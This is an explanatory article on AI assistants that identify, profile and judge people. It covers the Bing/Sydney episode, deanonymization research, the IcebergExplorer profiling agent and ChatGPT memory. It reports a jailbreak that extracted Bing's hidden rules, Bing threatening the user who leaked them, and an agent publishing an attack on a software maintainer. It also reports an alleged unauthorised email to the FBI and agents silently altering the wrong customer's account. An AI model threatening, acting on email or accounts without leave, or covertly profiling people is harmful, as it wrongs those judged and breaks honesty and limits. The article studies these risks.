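# AI assistants that look up and judge the people they talk to

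## What it means for an assistant to look up and judge the person it talks to

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. Many assistants can search the web during a conversation, and some keep notes about their users between conversations. An assistant with these abilities can work out who someone is, collect information about them online, judge them and act on that judgment. That person may be the assistant's own user or someone it talks to on another person's behalf, such as a job applicant or the seller in an email negotiation.

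### The Bing case

The best-known early case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft opened a new version of its search engine Bing to a select group of users. It included a chatbot, Bing Chat, that could search the web and write answers from the results. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, posed as a developer at OpenAI, which supplied Bing's underlying technology. He got the chatbot to print what appeared to be its hidden rules and its internal codename, Sydney, which it was supposed to keep secret under those rules. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later, after joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them, he asked Bing about himself.

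In *Bing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced von Hagen's question and the chatbot's answer. Von Hagen gave his name, asked what Bing knew about him and what its honest opinion of him was, and then asked whether protecting its rules from him mattered more than not harming him. The screen showed two searches, one for his name and one for "Bing Chat". The chatbot listed where he studied, a student project he had co-founded, his Twitter account with its 503 followers, and his recent tweet about its rules. It credited him with curiosity and intelligence, but also called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It ranked its rules above not harming him, warned that if he tried any more hacking, "I will report you to the authorities", and ended its reply with a smiley.

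Other screenshots show the same verdict in different words. Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reported one exchange in which the list of facts also included von Hagen's birthday and an internship at Tesla. Von Hagen suggested he might be able to shut the chatbot down, then accused it of bluffing. In its next reply, the chatbot threatened to pass his location to the authorities and to "ruin your chances of getting a job or a degree".

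Von Hagen told Time that he did not feel at risk from Bing itself, because it could do so little, but that he was "scared in the long term". Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, called the episode "a warning shot". Others thought the threat was an illusion. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, described the chatbot as "autocomplete on steroids" in The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. On the forum LessWrong, where von Hagen had also posted the lines, one commenter attributed them to science fiction in the training text, and another replied that simulated science fiction can still have real effects. The second commenter has the stronger argument, because a program without any grudge can still write a damaging sentence about a real person, and an employer who reads it may believe it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist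 at Princeton, told The Washington Post that Bing "sometimes defames real, living people" and that Microsoft had released it too quickly.

Microsoft's explanation in *The new Bing & Edge* was that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Session length is a poor explanation of what happened to von Hagen, because the answer that Willison copied was probably the first of its session. It opens with "Hello, this is Bing", and the leaked rules told the chatbot to introduce itself only at the start of a conversation. Tone fits somewhat better, since the question had pitted the chatbot's rules against von Hagen. Within days Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges, and an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) described Bing politely declining questions about how it worked. None of the reported changes concerned searches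 for a user's name.

### How the answer came about

Bing Chat ran on a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. At each turn, the model works from the hidden rules, the conversation so far and any other text the surrounding software supplies. It can also draw on what it learned in training, but according to the leaked rules, that knowledge ended at some point in 2021. It therefore could not have learned about a tweet from February 2023 in training.

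The tweet reached the model through retrieval, which means fetching text from the web or a database during a conversation to help answer. The rules allowed up to three searches per turn. The software adds the results to the text that the model continues. Here, that text included a set of rules described in their own wording as "confidential and permanent", search results showing that von Hagen had published them, and a question inviting the model to choose between the rules and him. A hostile reply is a fairly predictable continuation of that text. This explanation is a reconstruction, and Microsoft's post does not discuss the exchange.

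Bing Chat kept nothing between sessions, so each conversation had to start with a fresh search. Newer assistants often have a memory, a store of notes about the user that the software feeds into later conversations. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, describes how systems such as ChatGPT build a detailed profile of the user from past chats. This memory is separate from what a model absorbs in training. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that one can look for personal data in a memory feature and remove it, but a model's internal settings have no such place to look. Memory also makes a judgment last longer. If Bing had had one, "potential threat" could have affected every later conversation with von Hagen, even those on unrelated subjects.

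*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model chooses when to search, what to search for and how to act on what it finds. Bing's chatbot made the first two choices. Its rules confined its actions to the chat box, so it could write that it would report von Hagen but could not send the report. That safeguard disappears once a user connects an assistant to an email account. In September 2026 a user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their linked Gmail account without permission (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed the story, but it is ordinary for an assistant to have that kind of access.

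### Identify, compile, judge, act

Bing's single reply to von Hagen ran together four steps that can also happen separately, with different people learning the result of each.

Identifying someone means connecting the person in the conversation with one particular person in the world. Von Hagen made this easy by typing his name, but an assistant may also have an email address or even a person's writing style to work from. The provider's systems have the result, and so does any search service that receives the name as a query, but the person usually doesn't see it. Von Hagen did because Bing displayed its searches.

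Next the assistant compiles a profile, a collection of facts and inferences about that one person from several sources. Every item may already have been public, but the profile puts them together for the first time. Errors also enter at this stage. The technology site BGR noted that one of Bing's replies dated von Hagen's leaked document to 2022, a year too early. If the assistant prints a profile, whoever is using the assistant can read it, even if it describes someone else. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that after Kalie Robins shared a video of herself and her daughter singing, Meta's assistant began prompting her to look into information about her own family. Robins saw the prompts, but much of the information concerned her children.

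A judgment adds an evaluation of the person's character, trustworthiness, worth or risk. It is a fact that von Hagen had 503 followers, but calling him a potential threat is a judgment. Bing could have protected its rules without judging him, by declining to discuss them with anybody. Because Bing gave its judgment to von Hagen himself, he could at least dispute it, and the public heard of it only because he tweeted the lines (von Hagen, 2023). A judgment can also go to the user and never to the person judged, or stay inside the system where no human reads it.

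Acting on the judgment means treating the person differently because of it. The assistant might turn curt, refuse a request, warn a third party or publish something. Bing threatened von Hagen in a message addressed only to him. An agent with a blog can make its judgment public, as one did in 2026 when it published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib. When the action is less visible, the person may feel the effect without ever learning the cause. For example, their application might fail without anyone mentioning that the assistant had looked them up.

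A mistake in an early step carries into all the later ones. If the assistant identifies the wrong person, careful research makes the profile worse, because it adds true facts about someone else.

### Who is who

The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines two of the parties involved in such an exchange. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. In a looser sense, "deployer" also covers a private person who uses an assistant for their own tasks. The user is the person who gives the assistant its instructions. The interlocutor is the person it exchanges messages with, who may or may not be the user.

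In the Bing case, Microsoft was the provider, von Hagen was both user and interlocutor, and there was no separate deployer. In an invented example where the roles are separate, Anna Berg writes to a letting agency about a flat, and the agency's assistant handles the enquiry. It searches her name, finds a report of a different Anna Berg's fraud conviction, and sends the landlord a note calling the applicant a risky tenant.

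Here the company that built the assistant is the provider and the agency is the deployer. Berg is the interlocutor but not the user, since the assistant works for the agency. All four steps took place, but the first one failed, so an accurate report about a stranger became part of her profile. The judgment that followed would have been understandable if the report had been about her. The landlord learns the result but Berg doesn't, so she can't take a screenshot of it, as von Hagen could of what Bing wrote about him.

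### Why public facts can still raise a privacy problem

An assistant may invade someone's privacy even when it repeats public information, such as von Hagen's tweet or a fraud conviction reported in a newspaper. The best-developed argument for this is contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the social setting it belongs to. Patients who tell a doctor about their symptoms keep their privacy, even though the symptoms are no longer secret, unless the information reaches an employer.

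To test an information flow, one has to specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. Consent is the familiar example, but information can also pass in confidence, with notice, by purchase or because the law requires it. Changing any one of the five elements can turn an acceptable flow into a breach. In Nissenbaum's example, ten people each glimpsing a shopper's cart on ten different days is different from one party recording it every time.

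The Bing case contains two flows, one into the chatbot and one out of it. The table lists them alongside the note about Anna Berg.

| | From the web to Bing Chat | From Bing Chat to von Hagen | From the agency's assistant to the landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Websites, including Twitter | Bing Chat | The assistant |
| Recipient | A chatbot whose rules he had published | Von Hagen | The landlord |
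| Subject | Von Hagen | Von Hagen | Supposedly Berg, in fact a namesake |
| Type of information | Studies, projects, tweets | The same, plus a verdict | A criminal conviction, plus a verdict |
| Terms | Open posting, with no warning of this use | At his own request | Without Berg's knowledge or consent |

In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider allow three outcomes when one compares an information flow with the norms. The flow may conform, it may breach a norm, or no norm may cover it yet. A breach may still be acceptable, because a new practice can be better than the old one. When a flow breaches a norm or no norm covers it, the analyst weighs the interests of those affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

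On this test, the list of facts that Bing gave von Hagen looks harmless, because he asked for information about himself and got it. The flow of information into the chatbot is harder to classify. In February 2023 people had hardly begun to form expectations about chatbots reading their users' posts, so the third outcome, no norm, seems to fit. The threat was the most plainly wrong part of the reply, but it is mostly not a privacy issue, although carrying it out by exposing his personal details to employers would have been.

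Berg's case is clearer. Nissenbaum counts tenants giving building owners details of their financial standing as an appropriate flow of information. The applicant sends those details herself and knows what she has sent. In Berg's case, the information came from the assistant's note, concerned criminal history rather than finances, and was sent without her knowledge. The note would have needed justification even if the conviction had been hers.

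Contextual integrity does not fully account for judging. Its five parameters describe how information passes between parties, but an assistant can draw a damning conclusion from a harmless list without passing information to anyone. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add the use of information as a sixth parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. She also argues that the norms governing facts do not automatically govern conclusions drawn from them. A shop may properly hold a customer's purchase history, but that does not entitle the shop to use it to infer that she is pregnant. "Risky tenant" is the same kind of conclusion. Agents pose a further difficulty for the theory, because a single instruction can set one acting in many settings at once. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether contextual integrity needs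 revising, supplementing or replacing.

KC and colleagues apply the same theory to whole chains of events. In one of their examples, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare the illness to an insurer. The survivor tells a chatbot with a memory about their fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The draft answers leave out the cancer but mention regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. In the example, each step is lawful, and someone reviewing any single step would find nothing to correct.

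## How an assistant learns who it is talking to

Recognising a returning account, guessing a trait and identifying a person are different things. A login shows that today's user is the same as last week's, but not who that user is. A guess at a trait, such as age or profession, doesn't identify the user either, because it fits a great many people.

An account can lead to a name if its owner has given one, and a combination of traits can lead to a name by reducing the number of people who match. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that postcode, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of the US population. Someone with only those three facts would still need a list that connects them to names.

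Recognition can also work without a login. Some services pass users' messages to chatbot providers with the account details removed. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a provider could still link such messages to a known user's earlier chats. The software turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and looked for the earlier conversation with the most similar numbers. It correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of people using coding agents, though that figure rests on only about 30 people, and for up to about 10% of people using a general chatbot. At the same setting, it wrongly matched up to 10% of people who had no earlier chats on file. In the general chatbot data, a "user" was a scrambled network address plus browser settings, so the software recognised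 people without naming them. A provider that holds registered names could also name the people it recognised.

### Names, accounts and memory

People usually tell an assistant their name, as von Hagen did and as a flat-hunter does when she signs her enquiry. But two people can share a name, even within one company's customer list. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a test of 13 customer-service agents in which a second customer had the same name as the one writing in. When the second customer came first, each agent changed the wrong account without comment in 11 to 20 of 87 conversations. With a more complete customer lookup, 11 of the agents did so in at most two. Asking for a second identifier can also cause problems. In 141 of 147 failed conversations, two of the models had asked for an email address that the customer did not have. An assistant searching the open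 web has to tell apart far more people with the same name than it would in one company's records.

An assistant can also identify a user from account details, which the user may not realise it can see. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models who had written various texts. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that the account holder had written. The researchers then ran nearly all their tests through a direct connection to the models that passes on no account information. A stored memory that contains a name or an employer may also identify a user in a chat that mentions neither.

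### Clues in the conversation

People who withhold their names still mention jobs, towns and projects. It is hard to measure how well such clues identify someone, because the researcher needs to know the right answer, and people who are really hiding don't supply it. Lermen and colleagues therefore studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, leaving out names, account handles, personal web addresses and anything else that would lead straight to the person in a search. It kept institutions, interests and rough demographics. An agent with web search then tried to name each person from the summary, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

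The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. Its recall, the share of all the people it could have identified that it named correctly, was 67% (226 of 338). Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). A system can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall. Recall matters most to someone who hopes to stay anonymous, while precision matters more to someone an assistant is about to judge, because at 90% precision one in ten profiles would describe the wrong person.

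The researchers ran the agent on three smaller groups as well.

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists in published interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

The career group did worst on recall, probably because many of its members discussed software in general terms without mentioning employers or projects. The scientists are the most realistic group. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, partly redacted to protect them, and the researchers tried to match the 33 in which people talked about their past research. The researchers had no answer key, so they checked the matches by hand and say the true rate is uncertain.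 In the other three groups, people had made their identities public and had probably left more clues than someone trying to hide would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

### Matching profiles in a large pool

A test that uses web search can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. For a more controlled test, the same researchers gave their system one profile and a fixed pool of candidates. A model extracted distinctive facts from each person's posts, and the system compared embeddings to produce a shortlist. A model then chose the most likely candidate or none, and the system could use a confidence score to hold back weak matches.

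In the first of these experiments, the system matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles. An older statistical method, adapted from a 2008 attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%. With the threshold set at 90%, the system's share fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000.

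For the other experiments, the researchers split real Reddit users' comments into two profiles and tested whether the system could match them. In one, they treated what 9,781 people had written in the main film forum as one profile and what they had written in smaller film forums as the other, keeping only the films, ratings and dates. At 90% precision, the system matched just 8.5% of the pairs. It matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both. When the researchers instead split people's whole comment histories by date, with a year's gap between the halves, the system matched a third of the pairs at 99% precision.

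Little of this still requires expertise. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) repeats the 2008 Netflix attack with general-purpose agents. Given only plain-language instructions and two to eight inexact ratings per person, the agents did about as well as the purpose-built method.

In the headline results, however, everyone had a match in the pool. Many people whom an assistant deals with have no profile to find, and that lowers precision. Lermen and colleagues give the relation, here with simpler letters:

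precision = pT / (pT + pW + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of people who have a match in the pool. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and W is the share whom it matches to someone else. F is the share of people without a match who are given one anyway. Suppose that T is 50% and that W and F are both 2% (invented figures). If everyone has a match, precision, the share of the system's matches that are correct, is 96%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, the same system's precision is 20%.

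A stricter threshold can make up for some of this. The researchers estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision, though such estimates are unstable when matches are so rare. An assistant that always offers its best guess applies no threshold, so it can't reduce its errors this way.

### Writing style

Writing style can also reveal who wrote a text. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent that measures features of a news article, such as sentence length, variety of words and punctuation, and passes the figures to a language model for comparison with other articles. They first gave it 500 articles by a suspected author and asked which articles in a mixed set were by the same person. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.827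 out of a maximum of 1.

It did far worse without a suspect. Its first guess was right 7.8% of the time when it had a prepared database of journalists, and never when it had to find candidates through web search. The main obstacle was drawing up the list of suspects. Its list of 20 names included the true author in 78% of cases with the database, but only 1.2% without it.

*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, describes tests that the journalist Kelsey Piper ran two months later, in April 2026. One model seemed able to identify her from her writing alone, without a database or a search. She gave 125 words from an unpublished draft about a foreign political comedy to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Piper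 had memory switched off and was using a private mode, and she got the same result through a direct connection to the model and on a friend's computer. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT also identified her from the review and the essay. Piper notes that the essay was about competitive debating, which may have been a clue.

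Others who tried the test on themselves had mixed results. One blogger found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all recognised three short unpublished texts, but none recognised any of four college application drafts from 2003. A much less prolific writer reported that Claude reliably named him from two paragraphs on a sport he had hardly ever written about. Another person had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on topic than style. Somebody who had written a lot online, but in scattered forum replies under pseudonyms, was not recognised. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got Claude to recognise a passage from his 2019 book, though this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

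Saved preferences can distort such tests. One of Piper's readers kept getting the wrong writers, then realised that most of them were on a list of favourite authors in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Another reader suspected that the model associated this guessing game with Piper. That can't be the whole explanation, because when other people played the game, the model named them.

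*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) calls earlier studies unreliable because the texts contained obvious clues and the models might have seen them in training. The test by Desai and colleagues, published in December 2026, largely avoids the second problem because its main material was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. One of the researchers, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time from a single review, with no web search or list of candidates. Giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews.

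Obvious clues remained, but they don't account for the results. In a separate set of published reviews from other fields, the model named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. The topic wasn't enough either. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2% of the time when the researchers gave it only the reviewed paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% when they gave it the review itself.

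### People with little published writing

All these successes depend on how much of the author's writing the model has already read. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 identify who wrote recent Reddit comments of at least 200 words. It gave the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, 13% for people who had posted 1 to 50 times, and 2% for people who had not posted there. With short stories and novel excerpts, it named every author who had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but correctly attributed only 4% of the texts by authors without a profile there. A Reddit username also doesn't identify a person unless something else connects the two.

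So a model is unlikely to identify an ordinary person from style alone, but it may name someone else. Piper tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names. Claude did not identify them, but in one case it guessed Piper and another member of the same private chat group, both close friends of the author. It attributed another friend's text to a different friend. Piper's explanation is that people pick up verbal habits from those around them. If she is right, the person most likely to be blamed for an anonymous text is the most widely published member of the author's circle. The evidence is only a handful of informal tests, but an innocent person could plausibly be blamed for someone else's words in this way.

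Models differ in how often they make such mistakes with confidence. In the tests on public texts, Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80% in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

For most people, the facts they mention are a bigger risk than their writing style. A job title, a town and a former employer may lead to someone's LinkedIn page even if they have never published any writing. The evidence comes mainly from programmers, academics and keen forum users, so it would be a mistake to apply a figure like 67% to the general public. A three-sentence message to a letting agency gives an assistant much less information, although it does include the sender's name.

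Assistants' low success rates at identifying people by their writing style may rise. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of the Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. Letting Fable 5.2 reason for as long as possible also raised its accuracy from 8% to 44% on 19 accounts that it rated as only a little familiar. Rewriting the Reddit comments with another AI gave limited protection, reducing Opus 5.5's success rate from 17% to 10%.

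### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Models readily generate explanations of how they recognised someone. Piper called the ones she got "absolute nonsense", even though the names were right. One of Claude's explanations was that the effective altruism movement famously loves the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. A model generates an explanation like any other text, as a plausible continuation of what came before, so it may not describe the computation that produced the name.

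Desai and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasons affected its answers in a related task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the first AI writing tools. The researchers took 190 texts that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. Almost none of the model's verdicts changed, and no more than when it judged the same unedited texts twice. The dates it cited seem to have had little influence on its answers.

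Explanations are somewhat useful. When the researchers had a model check 5,414 factual claims from explanations of the peer reviews, it found support for about 96%. Right answers also tended to cite specific technical points or earlier research, while wrong ones tended to describe the general format of a review. But a fact about a person is true whether or not they wrote the text, so it does little to confirm the match.

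In any single case, a model's denial that it knows someone is not much better as evidence. On average, a model's rating of how well it knows a name does predict whether it can recognise that person's writing. But when the less prolific writer whom Claude kept naming asked it in a separate chat what it knew about him, it said it knew nothing.

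## How scattered facts become a profile, and how the profile goes wrong

Once an assistant has connected someone with a name, it can collect facts about them. Facts that mean little separately can together suggest things that no website has published. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a volunteer who let an AI agent search for them online. The volunteer had often posted from cafés near work in one city, from another city at weekends, and about expensive restaurants in both. From these posts the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed that all of this was right and found it deeply shocking.

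### Three levels of information

Chen and colleagues sort personal information by how much work it takes to obtain. The easiest facts to get are those a keyword search will find, such as an email address or a link to a professional page.

Other facts must be inferred from clues in a single text. In an example from earlier research, a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and remembers watching Twin Peaks after school. Melbourne is known for hook turns, and Twin Peaks began in 1990, so a reader can guess the blogger's city and approximate age.

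The deepest level consists of patterns that appear only across several sources. Suppose someone posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a conference, with their name covered up. Another of their posts mentions good food near campus, and the platform shows the city they are posting from. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and institutions. Anyone who searches that list for a first author from that university can name the person.

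The 60 people the researchers surveyed rated deeper levels as more invasive, but they disagreed widely about whether a stranger invades someone's privacy at all by researching them from public information. Many seem to object more to what a stranger can conclude from public pages than to the stranger reading them.

The deeper levels are also harder to check. A reader can compare an email address with the page it came from, or reread a blog post to see whether an inference from it holds. But a pattern drawn from five websites does not appear on any one of them, so checking it means repeating the investigation or asking the person.

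### An agent that compiles profiles

According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), profiling from messy public posts used to take too much expertise and time to do on a large scale. Early experiments with language models still relied on people to select suitable texts and list the traits to look for. Newer agents gather the raw posts themselves and decide what to record.

Chen and colleagues built such an agent, IcebergExplorer, and gave it only a person's full name and main institution. It works in up to five rounds. In each round, a language model writes search queries based on what the agent has found so far, then scores the results for relevance, novelty and likely value. The agent opens the most promising pages, extracts the passages about the person and discards any page that the model can't confidently match to them. It also examines photographs. It then adds new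 facts to the profile, updates old ones and deletes any that the new evidence contradicts. At the end of the round, the model looks for patterns across the whole profile and suggests what to search for next.

This design makes the agent thorough, but it can also spread a mistake. If a page about someone else with the same name passes the check, its contents can become search terms in the next round. To limit this, the agent refers back to the original name and institution at every step.

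The main test covered 30 people who had agreed to take part, all first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference. Annotators checked every fact by hand. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same task for comparison.

| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Facts that were right | Time per person | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
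| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 Coder | 19 | 78% | 2 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-4o as a chatbot, with search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes | 0% |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | – |

With Gemini, the agent found about 89 correct facts per person and about seven wrong ones. The students found 15 and made no mistakes, so their profiles were much more reliable but revealed far less about each person.

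The study's headline claim of over 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3 a person combines results from different runs. The cost is for Gemini, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o met the speed and accuracy figures but refused nearly a third of the requests. Among ordinary chatbots and research tools with web search, accuracy ranged from under 1% of facts right for Meta AI to 92% for GPT-4o.

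Accuracy also depended on the type of fact. Averaged across the four models, 97% of the accomplishments the agent listed, such as publications and awards, were correct, but only 52% of the personality traits, values and beliefs were. This category, the closest to a judgment of character, had the lowest average accuracy, though results ranged from 21% for GPT-4.1 to 98% for Gemini and 100% for GPT-4o. It is also hard to see how an outside annotator could verify someone's personality.

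In a second test, the agent, running on GPT-4.1, profiled 30 volunteers of varied occupations and ages, who then checked the results. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers marked 92% of them as right. The same model had scored 79% with the academics. The volunteers may have confirmed inferences that outside annotators could not, or they may have been more generous.

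The web addresses show the opposite pattern. For the academics, nearly all the addresses the agent collected with GPT-4.1 worked and led to pages about the right person. For the volunteers, only 70% did. Academics have institutional pages with their names on them and most people don't, so the right pages are probably harder to find for an ordinary person.

The results do not transfer directly to someone like a flat-hunter. Chen and colleagues chose academics as a worst case because so much reliable information about them is online, and they think the exposure they measured is probably an upper bound. Both groups were small, and everyone in them had agreed to take part. The agent began with an institution as well as a name, which makes it much easier to rule out other people with the same name. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and a current one could probably find more.

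Better evidence will be hard to get. Du and colleagues point out that automated profiling has no generally accepted test, partly because a good one would need a large collection of real people's posts labelled with sensitive facts about them. Some researchers use invented people instead, but their posts may not resemble those of real people.

### Profiles built from conversation

An assistant with a memory can compile a profile without searching the web. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the notes ChatGPT had saved about its users. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them to research. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the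 80 users.

The researchers first checked who had decided to save each entry. They searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. They attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT's own initiative. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the search words they list are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. If the search covered only English, it would have missed requests in Italian or German.

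Even so, the gap between 4% and 96% is far too wide for that to reverse the finding. The finding conflicts with OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which defines saved memories as "details you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". But another OpenAI page, which Dash and colleagues quote, warns that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

The researchers classified the entries by giving each one to GPT-4o along with the GDPR's definitions. The model marked 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data that the law specially protects, mostly health information. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74%. The 28% is therefore a rough figure. It is probably also low in legal terms, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable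 person as personal data, which would arguably cover almost everything in a named user's account.

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. But 7% of the 2,050 entries, or about 143, were sensitive, and users had requested only 84 entries in total. Even if all 84 were sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries would remain that nobody had asked for, assuming both counts are roughly right.

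GPT-4o also marked 52% of entries as containing psychological information, and the researchers' own labels for this category matched the model's 93% of the time. This broad category covers emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and the understanding of figurative language. Nearly three-quarters of the entries in it recorded a desire. Some entries were intimate, such as a note that a user feared failure in major career decisions, while others recorded little more than a wish to get better at something.

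The memories were mostly faithful to what users had written. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's own messages or earlier memories, although a long history will contain most common words anyway. In a stricter check of whether each entry followed from the conversation, GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. At these rates, a user with the average of about 32 entries would have roughly three that are weakly supported or unsupported.

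ChatGPT's memory has changed since the researchers collected their data. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads through past chats and continually rewrites what the system stores about the user. A first version arrived in April 2025 alongside the saved notes, and Thurrott, a technology news site, says the much-expanded version began on 4 June 2026. The Decoder describes the result as narrative dossiers sorted by topics such as work, hobbies and travel. The 96% figure is therefore much less meaningful now, because the new process is designed to work without requests.

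Users can now read a summary of their profile and correct it. But OpenAI says the summary shows highlights, so an error in the profile could affect answers without appearing there.

### Five kinds of error

Profiles go wrong in at least five ways. They may contain outdated facts, invented facts, misreadings of sources, text that someone has planted, or facts about another person with the same name. Researchers have measured each of these errors, but rarely in profiles of ordinary people, so most of the figures below come from related tasks.

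A profile can go wrong when facts that were once true become outdated. OpenAI acknowledges that its older saved memories tended to do this, as when ChatGPT recommended restaurants in Singapore to a user who had long since gone home. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in the company's own tests, accuracy on questions where the passage of time matters rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the 2026 one. The newer system still got about one answer in four wrong.

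Deleting information does not always stop an AI system from using it. Chen and colleagues recount a case in China in which an AI app, given a name and a university, allegedly returned the person's social media account even though the original post had been deleted. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) cites tests by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology in which chatbots sometimes brought up memories that the user had told them to delete. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.

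Some errors in a profile are invented and have no source. Chen and colleagues measured this directly by asking models about the 30 academics with web search turned off. DeepSeek V3 never refused and gave about three facts per person, none of them right. GPT-4o refused a tenth of the requests and did no better on the rest. Some of these "facts" may have been true of other people, but a reader could not have told which.

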